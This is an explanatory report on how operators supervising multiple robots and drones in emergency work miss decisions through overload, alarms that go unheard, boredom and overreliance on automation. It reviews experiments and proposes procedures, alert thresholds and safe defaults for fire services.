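Attentional tunnelling means focusing so strongly on one problem that other important information goes unnoticed. Dehais, Causse and Tremblay (2011), in *Mitigation of Conflicts with Automation*, produced it in an experiment with 23 French defence staff and a real ground robot. Participants had to drive the robot close to a target and read the messages on both sides. As they did this, the experimenter triggered a low-battery warning and the robot started driving itself back to base.

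The screen showed the failure in three ways: the battery icon turned orange with a "Low battery" message, the control mode flashed, and the mission status changed to "Back to base". Everyone had practised this failure once and knew to let the robot return. Of the 12 people who received only these warnings, eight kept trying to read the target. The robot's behaviour surprised them, but they said they had noticed none of the changes.

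For the other 11, the system stopped the robot and removed the video for one second. It then showed an explanation for three seconds and left it on screen for three more after the video returned behind it. All 11 noticed the failure, and ten let the robot go. The other deliberately carried on, believing there was enough power left. After the warning, this group spent 60% of the time looking at the video, compared with 91% for the group without the interruption.

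Dehais and colleagues recommend removing information only as a last resort in very dangerous situations, because even a short interruption can affect safety. For example, a drone operator flying near a mast might need the video during the interruption.

Dehais, Causse and colleagues (2012), in *Cognitive conflict in human–automation interactions*, used the same scenario with 13 people who had operated robots before. Nine persisted with the target, and none of them looked at the battery display. The two studies may share participants, so the second may not independently confirm the first. The researchers timed the failure for the most absorbing part of a four-minute mission, so the results do not show how often tunnelling occurs at fires.

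Eye tracking would show when an operator is fixed on one video, but a supervisor can also spot problems without it. If a robot keeps turning away and the operator keeps pulling it back, the operator may not know why it is turning. The supervisor can quickly check whether an operator has lost track of the rest of the team by asking, "What is drone three doing?"

### Alarms that go unheard

A sound can reach an operator who is looking elsewhere, but a busy operator may not notice it, a failure researchers call inattentional deafness. In *The Role of Cognitive and Perceptual Loads in Inattentional Deafness*, Causse, Imbert and colleagues (2016) had 20 students guide one or two simulated aircraft along a corridor. The students also had to click on visual warnings beside other aircraft and press a button when they heard a high-pitched tone.

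They missed 29% of these tones when guiding one aircraft and 46% when guiding two. They missed only 2% when they had nothing to do except listen, so the tones were clearly audible. Adding more aircraft to watch, without more warnings, made no significant difference. This suggests that guiding aircraft mattered more than the number of objects on the screen.

The students guided two aircraft about as accurately as one, but they responded to fewer of the visual warnings when guiding two. For a drone operator, the equivalent sign of overload is probably unanswered routine radio calls.

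In an earlier version of the task, software calculated the aircraft's headings, and participants missed about 6% of tones in the demanding condition. In the new version, participants had to do the arithmetic themselves, and Causse and colleagues think this contributed greatly to the increase in missed tones. A fire service could spare operators similar work, for instance by showing the minutes of flight left instead of a battery percentage they have to convert.

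Operators are even more likely to miss an alarm when there are several different sounds. In *Busy and confused?*, 60 people did a simulated aviation task while listening for a target tone. They missed 0.5% when it was the only tone and they had no other mental load, but 69% with three different tones and a high load. These experiments used plain, frequent tones, whereas real alarms are usually rarer and more distinctive, so the percentages may not apply to a fire. The results are still a good reason not to assume that an operator has received a message just because the alarm has sounded.

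### When the number of robots changes

Removing robots may not relieve an operator immediately. *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (Hunt, Landowska and colleagues, 2026) reports two online studies with 34 participants in total. Each participant watched seven-second clips of simulated drones in four colours. One drone vanished partway through each clip, and participants then named its colour and rated their workload from 1 to 7.

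The first study had 16 participants and changed the number of drones by two at a time, between 4 and 20. Workload tended to stay raised after a small reduction. For example, people might find 12 drones harder after a clip with 14 than after another clip with 12. After a small increase, workload ratings were equal to or lower than when the number stayed the same.

The second study had 18 participants and changed the number of drones by 4 to 16. The pattern still appeared with changes of four drones, though it was weaker for reductions, but neither effect appeared with changes of eight or more. With these larger changes, accuracy fell after increases and improved after reductions. Hunt and colleagues suggest adding robots gradually and using larger reductions to reset the operator's workload.

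The study does not show what happens in real missions, because participants had no requests to answer and made no decisions about a fire, and software can often report a lost drone automatically. The researchers also drew their conclusions about workload from graphs without reporting significance tests. In their preprint, Hunt and colleagues predicted that large jumps would push workload further from its usual level, but in the published version they predicted what they found, a return towards that level. The reset is therefore an idea to test in exercises, and a service should not delay recalling one drone because it cannot recall several.

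### A procedure for surges

Operators need a plan before a surge begins. Wong and Seet (2017), in *Workload, awareness and automation in multiple-robot supervision*, describe several ways in which people cope with overload. Some accept a plan that is good enough, or drop the less important tasks. Others drop tasks at random, including urgent ones. A fire service can reduce that risk by practising a fixed procedure:

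1. Start when any request has used half its time without an answer, or as soon as the operator asks for help.
2. Leave requests with an acceptable default to that default.
3. Answer the others in order of deadline. If they will not all fit, give up the one whose loss would do least harm.
4. Park or recall robots whose work can wait.
5. Call a second operator when the procedure starts, because that person needs time to catch up.

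The halfway point is a suggestion to try in exercises. Waiting until the first deadline has passed would be too late.

Ranking requests by harm alone can lead the operator to miss deadlines. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) notes that answering the most serious question first is optimal when every answer takes the same time and only the person can supply it. That rule reduces total delay, weighted by seriousness, but it does not ensure that each request is answered by its deadline. Suppose the wildfire operator receives four requests almost together and needs 60 seconds for each. The table lists them in order of arrival, and its last four columns give the time at which the operator finishes each one.

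| Request | Deadline | Harm if late | Order of arrival | Earliest deadline first | Greatest harm first | Default first, then deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone has lost its video | 300 s | Low | 60 s | 240 s | 240 s | 180 s |
| Drone has a low battery | 60 s | Moderate | 120 s, late | 60 s | 180 s, late | Flies home by itself |
| Possible spot fire behind the crew | 180 s | Very severe | 180 s | 180 s | 60 s | 120 s |
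| Is the north road still open? | 90 s | Severe | 240 s, late | 120 s, late | 120 s, late | 60 s |

The operator answers the question about the road in time only with the last ordering. This ordering works because the drone with the low battery can fly home without an answer, which gives the operator a minute for a decision that has no acceptable default. The operator still needs to see the whole list because a new radio message can change the ranking.

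Some requests have the same cause and need only one answer. If the wind shifts and four drones each send a request about whether to stay clear of the same valley, one answer should apply to all four. Similarly, after the San Francisco blackout, Waymo began giving its cars information about power outages so that they could cross junctions with unlit traffic lights more decisively.

Operators can reduce their workload by parking or recalling robots, a form of load shedding. With the neglect and interaction times from the earlier wind-shift example, four drones wait an average of 68 seconds for attention. Parking one reduces the wait to 39 seconds, and parking two reduces it to 16. The operator should park the drones whose pictures matter least and keep flying the one that is watching the crew's way out.

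Recalling robots also takes attention, so an operator should be able to send several to agreed places with one command. Waymo paused its service during the blackout, directed its cars to pull over and park, and returned them to their depots in waves. A fire service could bring drones back at intervals to avoid crowding the landing area.

An emergency service can also easily send robots out again too soon. *When Hospital Robots Ask Staff for Help* (2026) describes a cautious rule under which a simulated hospital sends out a robot only if no requests are waiting and at least two suitable workers are free at each stage where the robot needs help. An emergency service could adapt this rule by launching a parked drone only once the operator's queue is empty.

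If a second operator takes over two of the four drones, the average wait falls to 16 seconds, the same as when those two are parked, but the team keeps their pictures. If both operators answer requests from all four, the wait falls to about 9 seconds. These figures leave out the handover. Sharing all four drones also requires both people to keep track of every drone, and each may assume that the other is dealing with a request.

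Operators could also divide the work by type. In *HELP* (2026), a system for training robots, two people typically supervise 12 robots. One watches them on site and resets them, while the other takes remote control when a robot needs help. This is meant to limit switching between tasks. At a wildfire, one person could check possible spot fires while the other handled batteries, lost video and routes.

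Adding an operator does not always help much. In *Beyond Robot Fan-Out*, Whetten, Goodrich and Guo identified limits on what several operators can gain by sharing robots, and found that specialisation was related to performance. The first operator should therefore hand the new one a named group of drones or a named task, and say aloud which requests are still open.

### When the safe default does harm

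Whether a default action is safe depends on the surroundings. Fortune (2025) quotes Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving vehicle safety, as saying that driverless vehicles generally stop and ask for remote help when they are unsure. Stopping is usually sensible for one car on a quiet street. During the blackout, however, more than 1,500 Waymo cars stalled at dark junctions or in traffic lanes, according to San Francisco's county transportation authority (SFCTA, 2026). At least three directly hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on the way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout.

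Koopman called the event an "operational management failure" and did not think the cars' software had failed. According to SFCTA, Waymo declined to disclose its ratio of remote operators to vehicles, so it is hard to judge how much extra staff would have helped. The company did say it had since created a triage system for operational problems.

Some of the stalled cars also blocked one another. Stanford CIS, a centre that studies internet law, points out that clearing such a jam could require moving the cars in a particular order, which is difficult if remote staff treat each car separately. Drones have a similar problem if they all fly home at once along the same route. A service should therefore check what happens when all its robots use their default behaviour at once, as well as when only one does.

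It is harder to decide what a robot should do when it finds a victim, asks the operator to confirm, and receives no answer. If a ground robot stays beside someone lying in a smoky corridor, its camera keeps the person in view and its position shows the crew where to go. But it may also block the crew's way, and if it stops spraying water, the fire may reach the victim sooner. If it drives on, it clears the corridor but may leave nobody watching the victim.

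The service needs to handle the robot's actions separately from the unanswered question of whether someone is in the corridor. If it can do so safely, the robot could move to a place where it keeps the possible victim in view without blocking the corridor, and continue any spraying that is protecting the person. The question should stay open, and if the operator doesn't answer in time, the system should send the image and location to a second operator or the incident commander. It should never treat a missing answer as a decision that the corridor is empty.

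The same approach helps with less dramatic cases:

| Usual default | When it could do harm | A possible alternative |
|---|---|---|
| A drone flies home after losing contact | It was the only one watching the crew's way out | It stays until its battery reaches the return limit, and the commander receives a warning |
| A drone hovers while it waits for an answer | Smoke or a helicopter is approaching | It moves to a holding area agreed in advance |
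| A ground robot stops when unsure | It is in a doorway or in front of a fire engine | It backs into the last clear space on its route |
| A water cannon shuts off after losing contact | Its spray is protecting firefighters | It keeps spraying, and the crew receives a warning before the water runs out |

These alternatives can fail too. A robot that backs away in thick smoke may hit someone, and a cannon that keeps spraying may endanger people who have moved into its path. Cummings and Mitchell warn that even if each robot has a backup plan, a mission is likely to suffer if waiting times grow unexpectedly. A default gives the operator time, but the robots' information can soon go out of date.

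A fire service can test its defaults by telling the operator to stop answering for five minutes during an exercise. The exercise should use empty rooms and have a safety crew present. The service should then check where each robot ended up, what it is blocking and which questions nobody received.

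## Preventing missed decisions when the operator has too little to do

An operator can also miss a request when nothing else needs attention. At least four things can cause this, though people often blame boredom or complacency, and a remedy for one cause may not help with another. For example, the wildfire operator might be two hours into a night watch when a drone films a warm patch behind the crew.

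| What goes wrong | How the operator misses the patch | Proposed cause |
|---|---|---|
| Detection falls over a long watch | Looks at the screen but does not notice it | Hours of watching lower alertness or use up attention |
| Boredom and distraction | Is reading a phone when it appears | The work offers too little to do |
| Excessive reliance on automation | Sees it but assumes the software would have marked a real fire | The software has nearly always been right |
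| Loss of the picture needed to take over | Gets a warning but has to work out where the crew is before acting | The drones have been making the choices, so the operator has stopped following them |

### Why detection falls during a long watch

In 1957 the psychologist Norman Mackworth defined vigilance as readiness to detect and respond to small changes that occur at random times. In his best-known experiment, from the 1940s, people watched a clock hand for two hours and reported when it jumped twice as far as usual. They missed more jumps after the first half hour. Researchers call this the vigilance decrement. *Multisensor Measurement of Train Driver Mental Fatigue* (2026) defines it as a falling chance of noticing rare but relevant events over a continuous watch.

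Researchers disagree about why operators with too little to do miss decisions. In *Using Variable-Rate Alerting to Counter Boredom in Human Supervisory Control*, Mkrtchyan, Macbeth and colleagues cite work from 1999 that attributes the problem to low arousal, meaning that a quiet task fails to keep people alert, and a 2008 paper that argues watching for rare events can be demanding. Extra work should help an under-stimulated operator, but if the watch itself is tiring, it should make things worse and the operator needs a rest.

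Recent studies suggest that monitoring isn't always light work. In *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (2026), people had a higher workload and poorer awareness when monitoring autonomous aircraft than when monitoring ground vehicles. The researchers attribute this to the demands of the situation and poorer understanding of it, not to a shortage of attention. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, describe conflicting results for partly automated cars. Some studies found that people supervising the car had a less than ideal workload, while others measured about the same workload as in manual driving. A fire service therefore shouldn't assume that an operator who appears to have little to do is rested.

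Ficarella, Maille and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance*, tried to separate the effect of a long session from the effect of long waits. Their 12 participants watched a simplified autopilot for about 90 minutes and judged each significant change it made. The changes came 8 to 92 seconds apart, timed so that participants could not use the time already waited to predict the next one. Participants answered more slowly after longer waits. They looked around the display less both after long waits and late in the session, but blinks, eyelid opening and other eye measures differed between the two conditions.

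So an operator can lose focus on a task within a minute or two, not only after hours on watch. The study provides less evidence about missed decisions, because its analysis of response times excluded the changes that participants never responded to, about 10% of the total by the researchers' count. A wait of 92 seconds is also very short compared with the waits on a night watch.

### Boredom and distraction

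One theory is that bored operators look for something else to do. Another is that attention shrinks to fit an undemanding task, leaving the operator with less capacity when something happens. Mkrtchyan and colleagues cite a 1975 study in which air traffic controllers who reported high boredom reacted more slowly than those who reported little.

*Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control* (Cummings, Mastracchio and colleagues, 2013) reports the best-known experiment on this problem with unmanned vehicles. Thirty people each supervised four simulated vehicles for four hours. They chose areas to search, identified targets and approved attacks on the hostile ones, while software planned the routes and asked for their input every 10, 20 or 30 minutes. Only four targets appeared in the whole session. Participants sat three to a room with phones, books, snacks and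 the internet, because real control rooms contain distractions too.

On average, participants gave the screen their full attention for 34% of the time, divided their attention for 22%, and ignored the screen for 44%. Full attention declined from the first hour to the third and then levelled off. Yet reaction times to the system's prompts generally fell over the session, perhaps because participants had learned how to answer them. If so, a bored operator may still deal well with events that the system announces, and the greater danger is an event that the operator has to notice without a prompt.

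Participants also gave themselves unnecessary work by adding searches and asking for new plans. The mission required their input about 2% of the time, but they kept themselves busy about 11% of the time, whichever interval they had been given.

The experiment shows that some people can be distracted for long periods and still do well. The second-best participant scored only 1% below the best by returning to the screen at regular intervals. Cummings and colleagues reported that this person was distracted for almost a third of the session, though Mkrtchyan and colleagues later gave about 45%. MIT News' *Driving drones can be a drag* overstated the findings by saying that operators performed better with a little distraction. The top performer paid the most attention, and across the group more attention went with slightly better scores (a correlation of 0.37, just short of the usual standard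 for statistical significance).

This strategy worked in a simulation where targets stayed available for an hour or more. It would be a poor model for an operator who has three minutes to confirm a spot fire, since the deadline could pass during a ten-minute break.

### Relying too much on automation

An alert operator who is watching the screen can still miss a decision by trusting the software. The usual explanation is that people check less after a long run of correct results. In *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments*, drivers repeatedly used a reliable, partly automated car before it failed at the end of their final drive. Nineteen of the 22 stepped in only after passing a speed-limit sign that the car had ignored, and two hit an obstacle. These figures alone do not prove that the earlier drives made people slower to respond, but they show how late a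 supervisor can step in after a series of uneventful trips.

Seeing the automation fail may not make people wary for long. In *How Can I Trust You?*, trust ratings from a group of 20 drivers fell after the first automation failure, but they were already rising again ten seconds after the second failure ended. The effect of showing operators the software's mistakes during training could wear off in the same way, although trust ratings don't measure how people check the automation.

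Operators who check less may be responding reasonably to reliable software. If a spot fire occurs on one watch in ten and the software misses one fire in 100, an operator who re-examines every image will catch a missed fire about once in 1,000 watches. That is too rare to teach operators to keep checking. Telling them to be less complacent is therefore unlikely to help much, and a service that needs the second check has to assign it to a specific person at a set time.

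Trust is also an unreliable warning sign. Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025) found in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* that people dealt with more of the automation's failures when they trusted it more than usual. In an earlier experiment by the same group, rising trust had slowed people down.

### Losing the picture needed to take over

An operator who has not been following a robot needs time to catch up before taking over. Wong and Seet describe how this delays intervention when one person supervises several robots. They also cite research on urban search and rescue in which operators with good situation awareness were nine times more likely to spot victims.

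In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that designers automate a job partly because they consider the operator unreliable, but then leave the operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate. These can be an arbitrary collection that nobody has designed support for. The operator also has to watch for failures of the automation, but even a motivated person cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. The operator's skills also fade, because the machine does the everyday work that would have maintained them. An operator who rarely has to step in therefore needs more training than before.

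In 2014 Linda Onnasch and colleagues tested part of this argument by combining 18 experiments that compared different degrees of automation. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* gives the example of an alarm that identifies a dangerous situation, which has a lower degree of automation than one that also recommends a response. Onnasch's team ranked the conditions within each experiment and calculated how closely the rankings matched, from −1 (opposite order) to 1 (same order).

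| As the degree of automation rises | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Routine performance | +0.51 |
| Performance after the automation fails | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | −0.29 |
| Workload as people rated it | −0.24 |

More automation helped while it worked and hurt when it failed, a pattern that researchers call the lumberjack effect because taller trees fall harder. The effect was much stronger in six experiments where the automation went from analysing information to choosing the action, with a correlation with recovery of −0.90. However, only two of those six experiments seem to have measured recovery, so that number is weakly supported. The method also used rankings instead of the size of each effect, so it cannot show how many seconds or errors the extra automation adds.

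Li, Wickens and colleagues ran the experiment in the set that comes closest to robotics, using a simulated robotic arm. More automation improved routine performance and lowered workload, but it also clearly reduced awareness.

The main dispute is whether the pattern holds for professionals. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning point out that only four of the 18 experiments used non-students, and that those four offer little support for the pattern. Only one of the four measured recovery after a failure, and it found no effect. Jamieson and Skraaning also tested licensed nuclear power crews in a full simulator, and *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019) reports that awareness rose with more automation, but the expected harm to performance during failures did not appear.

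Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that the software guiding the crews through their procedures should have failed. Instead, a valve in the plant got stuck while the software kept working. They added that the awareness test asked which readings mattered instead of what the readings were, that there were only eight crews in each condition, and that the crews had reported feeling more out of the loop. Jamieson and Skraaning kept to their conclusion in *The Harder They Fall?* (2020).

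The objection about the valve matters most for a fire service. When the software reports a new spot fire, the automation is still helping, as it was in the nuclear simulator. But the software could also miss the fire. That would be a failure of the automation, and the nuclear experiment doesn't show how well operators perform in that case.

Newer evidence supports a smaller version of the lumberjack effect. Griffiths and colleagues had 204 students prevent collisions between simulated aircraft. For half of them, the software only highlighted aircraft on converging paths, and for the other half it changed the aircraft's altitude. Both versions failed on six of 30 conflicts. Students who had been making the decisions themselves resolved the missed conflicts faster. In both groups, students resolved fewer of these conflicts when they felt more tired or more heavily loaded than usual, so a low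 workload cannot be the only danger. The frequent failures probably kept students more watchful than a dependable drone would.

### Where the risk lies in emergency work

Much of this research may not apply to a robot operator at the height of a fire, when the work is urgent, lives may depend on it, and the radio is rarely quiet.

The risk is greatest in the quiet parts of the job. Crews on standby can wait for hours, as the team with the robotic water cannon did under the Los Angeles freeway. Night watches over a wildfire resemble military drone shifts, which can last up to 12 hours, according to MIT News. A Predator pilot quoted by Mkrtchyan and colleagues described about 90% of the time as sheer boredom. The risk is less obvious in searches that find nothing. After a robot has filmed 40 empty rooms, its operator may reasonably expect the next one to be empty too, and could glance at it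 too quickly to notice someone inside.

Zhou and colleagues distinguish operators who watch camera feeds continuously from those who respond only to alerts. Operators who watch continuously may get worse at noticing things over time. Waiting for alerts avoids that, but the operator then depends on the software to detect everything and may know little about the situation when an alert arrives.

The most dangerous moment is probably the end of a quiet spell. Suppose the wind shifts after two uneventful hours and four drones send requests within a minute. The sudden activity may help the operator react, but they still have to work out where the crew is and what has changed. If this takes 90 seconds and each answer takes 40, the operator would finish the fourth answer after 250 seconds instead of 160, and a third or fourth request with a three-minute deadline would be answered late. An operator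 who had kept track of the crew's position would have answered all four in time.

### Remedies for quiet watches

Shorter watches are the obvious remedy if monitoring is tiring. Bainbridge's half hour is a sensible starting point, and the decline in attention over the first hours of the experiment by Cummings and colleagues also supports shorter watches. But neither source compared robot operators on short and long watches, so a service should test watch lengths in its own exercises.

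Rotation also takes time, because each new operator has to learn the situation. If two people alternate every half hour through an eight-hour night, they hand over 15 times, and with a five-minute overlap at each handover, both are on duty together for 75 minutes in total. Hourly turns cut this to 35 minutes. The person resting should not spend the break watching another screen. Wong and Seet cite evidence that short, light to moderate exercise can temporarily improve simple detection, though not clearly problem-solving, so a walk between turns may help.

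Useful secondary work might keep an under-stimulated operator involved, but some kinds can interfere with the vehicles. In the experiment by Cummings and colleagues, people who interacted more with the system found targets faster, but their vehicles lost track of known targets more often because the extra commands disrupted the software's plans. For each additional percentage point of time that operators were busy, the share of time that the vehicles tracked their targets was about 0.64 points lower. It would be safer to give a wildfire operator work that improves information about the scene without changing the drones' routes, such as updating the crew's position on the map or checking which roads are still open. The operator must be able to stop this work immediately. No experiment has shown that it prevents missed decisions at a fire.

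Mkrtchyan and colleagues tested periodic reminders on nine students, who each supervised four simulated vehicles in two four-hour sessions, one with doorbell-like chimes and one without. The chimes were more frequent at some times than at others, to encourage students to return to the screen regularly, a habit that had worked for the second-best participant in the earlier study. The chimes produced no overall benefit. The students were distracted only 12% of the time anyway, and some could not understand why a chime sounded when they were already paying attention.

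The researchers suggest that the chimes helped the most distracted student, whose attention rose and fell with them. He scored above average in the session with chimes and below average in the one without. But his own score was lower with chimes than without. The session with chimes was his first, so practice could explain the difference. This is very weak evidence for installing reminders, and operators who hear constant chimes could learn to ignore sounds.

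Planted test events help count missed decisions, and they may also keep operators looking by making finds less rare. However, operators could learn to respond to them without thinking, as can happen with train drivers. Many trains require the driver to press a pedal or acknowledge a signal regularly, but *Multisensor Measurement of Train Driver Mental Fatigue* explains that drivers can learn to do this automatically while their awareness declines. A test should therefore require a judgement, such as whether a warm patch lies in front of the crew or behind them. Quiet standby periods are a good time for such tests.

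The two boredom experiments give a service little basis for rejecting operators because of their personality or how easily they get bored. MIT News reports that conscientiousness was common among the top performers in the first experiment. In the follow-up by Mkrtchyan and colleagues, conscientiousness was only marginally linked to performance, and the best and worst performers were equally prone to boredom on a questionnaire. The follow-up had nine participants, too few to confirm or rule out a useful selection test.

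The evidence for leaving some tasks manual is stronger, though most of it comes from outside robotics. In a simulated combat flight described in *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014), people responded faster to a monitoring task when the computer found the target and they controlled the weapon than when everything was automatic. *Do Hands-On or Hands-Off Drivers Perform Better...?* (Hussain, Large and Harvey, 2025) studied drivers whose car stopped steering without warning. Those with their hands on the wheel first steered after 3.7 seconds on average, compared with 8.5 seconds for the others. Part of that gap may be the time it takes to reach the wheel, so it does not prove that hands-on drivers understood the situation better.

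It is less clear which tasks people should keep. The meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues supports leaving them some of the decisions. But in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, people recovered worse from failures when they no longer carried out the task themselves. Automating the decisions lowered their workload and improved their situation awareness. For a wildfire watch, one compromise is to let the drones follow the fire edge but have the operator choose the next area to inspect every 15 minutes. The operator has to look at the whole map to choose, and the drones can follow a default route if the operator is busy.

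The search missions in Brisbane showed that manual tasks become a burden when work picks up, so the operator needs an easy way to hand them back. Passing them back and forth automatically creates other problems. Operators can also practise steering outside real emergencies. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* describes an American aviation policy that pilots should keep practising manual flight even though automation does most of their flying. A fire service could likewise have each operator regularly fly a drone home by hand in an exercise, starting from an unfamiliar position with the software switched off.

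## Designing alerts, displays and assistants

Busy and bored operators both depend on the system to tell them when something needs a decision. An alert helps only if the operator notices it, believes it and can quickly see what it is about. The software needs to raise alerts sparingly enough that operators keep believing them, without missing real fires.

### False alarms and missed events

Suppose the wildfire drones' software checks 120 images an hour for spot fires, and one of those images shows a real fire. The software detects 95% of real fires and wrongly marks 5% of harmless images. In an average hour it produces:

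- 1 × 0.95 = 0.95 real alerts
- 119 × 0.05 = 5.95 false alerts

If software checks 120 images an hour, one of which shows a fire, and classifies 95% of each kind correctly, the operator gets about seven alerts an hour. Only about one is real, because there are 119 harmless images for every fire. If there is only one fire in an eight-hour night, the operator gets about 49 alerts, of which about one is real. An emergency service therefore can't tell from a maker's false-alarm rate what share of alerts will be real unless it also knows how often real events occur.

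In 1995, James Bliss and colleagues reported that most people in their experiment answered alarms about as often as the alarms were true. An operator who did the same with the wildfire alerts, without knowing which were real, would act on only about 13% of the fires, even though the software detects 95% of them. The operator has much less reason to skip alerts if the picture appears with each one and takes a few seconds to check.

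*How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) cites several experiments in which false alarms harmed performance and trust more than misses did, but in another it cites, easy misses and easy false alarms had similar effects on trust. It adds that the consequences may matter too, since a false alarm may only delay a train while a miss can kill someone. In a further experiment it cites, software that missed a fault and also highlighted a harmless area did more damage than the two errors did separately. A box around a sun-heated rock could draw the operator's eye away from a fire in the same picture.

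Letting software handle more alerts by itself reduces interruptions but creates another risk. *Connectedness, Cognitive Load, and Human-AI Oversight in Cyber Operations* (2026), a paper on computer security, warns that operators may learn to approve whatever the software does. It proposes regularly sending some cases to a person for review. This could keep a drone operator in the habit of checking, but missed fires are so rare that planted images would test the operator better.

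### Setting the threshold by the cost of each error

Detection software usually gives each image a score and raises an alert when the score passes a threshold. If the score is a reliable probability of fire, p, an alert is worthwhile when the expected cost of staying silent is higher than the expected cost of interrupting:

p × cost of a miss > (1 − p) × cost of a false alarm

If the service considers a miss 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the software should raise an alert whenever p is above 1 ÷ 101, or about 1%.

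The next table applies different thresholds to the wildfire example. It assumes that the scores for fires and for harmless images follow bell curves of the same width, a common simplification in signal detection theory (the mathematics of telling real events from noise). The last three columns give the hourly loss, expressed as an equivalent number of false alarms.

| Fires detected | Alerts an hour | Share that are real | Cost if a miss equals 20 false alarms | Cost if it equals 100 | Cost if it equals 1,000 |
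|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 20.9 | 1 in 21 | 20.2 | 21.0 | 30 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 1 in 7 | 7.0 | 11.0 | 56 |
| 90% | 3.6 | 1 in 4 | 4.7 | 12.7 | 103 |
| 80% | 1.7 | 1 in 2 | 4.9 | 20.9 | 201 |

The best of these settings detects 90% of fires if a miss is as bad as 20 false alarms, 95% if it is as bad as 100, and 99% if it is as bad as 1,000. For a fire that could cut off a crew, 1,000 seems more reasonable than 20. But the calculation assumes that the operator checks every alert, which is hard to believe when 20 out of 21 are false.

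Quicker checks also make a more sensitive setting practical. Checking 21 alerts an hour takes 14 minutes at 40 seconds each, but less than two minutes if the operator needs only five seconds to look at an enlarged picture beside a map of the crew's position.

The alert threshold can also vary by location. A faint patch behind a crew deserves an alert sooner than the same patch on ground that has already burned. The software could also mark a doubtful patch silently on the map and play a sound only for a likely fire. *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* cites driving research in which two-stage warnings improved awareness and reduced stress compared with single-stage warnings.

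### Robots that learn when to ask for help

Alerts about a stuck robot raise the same problem. A simple rule, such as asking for help after 12 seconds without movement, can interrupt the operator just before the robot frees itself. It also doesn't account for whether the operator could do anything useful.

In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) trained software to decide whether a robot exploring unknown ground should ask for help or carry on. At each step, the software estimates which option will lead to better results, using the robot's recent speed, movement and progress, the time since its last alert, and a map of nearby obstacles. It also learns to predict how much progress the robot would make alone and how much a person's help would add.

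The researchers used offline reinforcement learning, in which software learns from rewards and penalties in recorded missions instead of by trying things out. The data came from 134 simulated episodes in tunnel-like surroundings with narrow passages, dead ends and uneven ground. To add variety, the researchers also simulated human help using a model based on 27 novice and expert operators.

The software earned 1 point at each step in which the robot explored new ground and lost 1 point otherwise. When an alert led to help and then progress, the reward was:

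Reward = 1 + 10 ÷ (1 + e^(−gain))

The software earned points for the extra area explored after the robot received help. One extra square metre earned 8.3 points and five earned 10.9, but no gain could earn more than 11. The software lost 1 point if the help led to no progress. If nobody responded to an alert, it lost 1 point when the robot recovered by itself and gained 1 when the robot stayed stuck, because the alert had then been justified.

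Jiang and colleagues compared this software with a fixed-threshold system, which raised an alert if the robot moved less than 4 centimetres in 12 seconds or explored no new area in 10 seconds. They tuned those limits on separate missions, so the comparison was reasonably fair. They first ran 100 simulated missions, half with help modelled on experts and half with help modelled on novices.

| Simulated missions | Fixed threshold, expert help | Learned, expert help | Fixed threshold, novice help | Learned, novice help |
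|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored (square metres) | 199 | 232 | 190 | 217 |
| Recovery time after an alert | 71 s | 29 s | 101 s | 41 s |
| Area per alert (square metres) | 8.3 | 21.1 | 4.7 | 16.7 |

The learned system helped with both expert and novice operators, and it cut recovery time more with novices. A simpler learning method that did not plan ahead achieved much of the same improvement, with 224 square metres for expert help and 206 for novice help. A fire service might get much of the benefit from this kind of simpler system.

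The simulated operators answered every alert immediately, which real operators don't, so the researchers also ran a physical study. Twenty people, mostly novices, each supervised a four-legged Spot robot outdoors for three ten-minute sessions, in random order. They placed points on a map to guide the robot when it needed help. Meanwhile, they had to accept or reject objects the robot had detected.

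| Physical study, averages | No alerts | Fixed threshold | Learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts | None | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Area explored (square metres) | 569 | 596 | 678 |
| Alerts followed by help and progress | – | 47% | 63% |
| Recovery time | – | 14.0 s | 11.0 s |
| NASA-TLX workload | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |
| Trust in the robot | 3.35 | 3.73 | 3.48 |

With the learned system, people got 37% fewer alerts than with the fixed threshold, and the robot explored 14% more ground. Workload was significantly lower with the learned system than with the fixed threshold or no alerts, but recovery time and trust did not differ significantly. Workload was also lower with fixed-threshold alerts than with no alerts, and participants said alerts meant they didn't have to watch the robot continuously.

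Most of the reduction was in unsuccessful alerts. Multiplying the averages gives about nine unsuccessful and eight successful alerts per session with the fixed threshold, compared with about four unsuccessful and seven successful with the learned system. An alert that the operator ignored also counted as unsuccessful, so these figures partly measure the operator's behaviour.

The physical study used only one robot. It did not compare experts with novices, so the evidence that the system suits both comes only from simulated operators. Jiang and colleagues also did not report how accurately participants checked the detected objects, the task in the study closest to confirming a victim. Exploring more ground does not necessarily mean missing fewer decisions, as the experiment with 24 robots and unmarked victims showed.

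The learned system is most likely to request help when the robot is struggling and a person could free it, so it may send no request when nobody can. But the incident commander still needs to know if that robot is blocking a stairwell or no longer monitoring a crew's way out. The display should therefore always show that a robot is stuck, even if the software doesn't alert anyone. A fire service would also have to change the rewards used in training, because rewarding a robot for exploring more ground gives it no incentive to send a query about a possible survivor in a room it has already covered.

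Robots should also report when they change what they are doing. *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* (2026) includes a requirement to notify the operator of mode changes in safety-critical operations. A small label may not be enough, since most people in the low-battery experiment did not notice "Back to base" on their screens.

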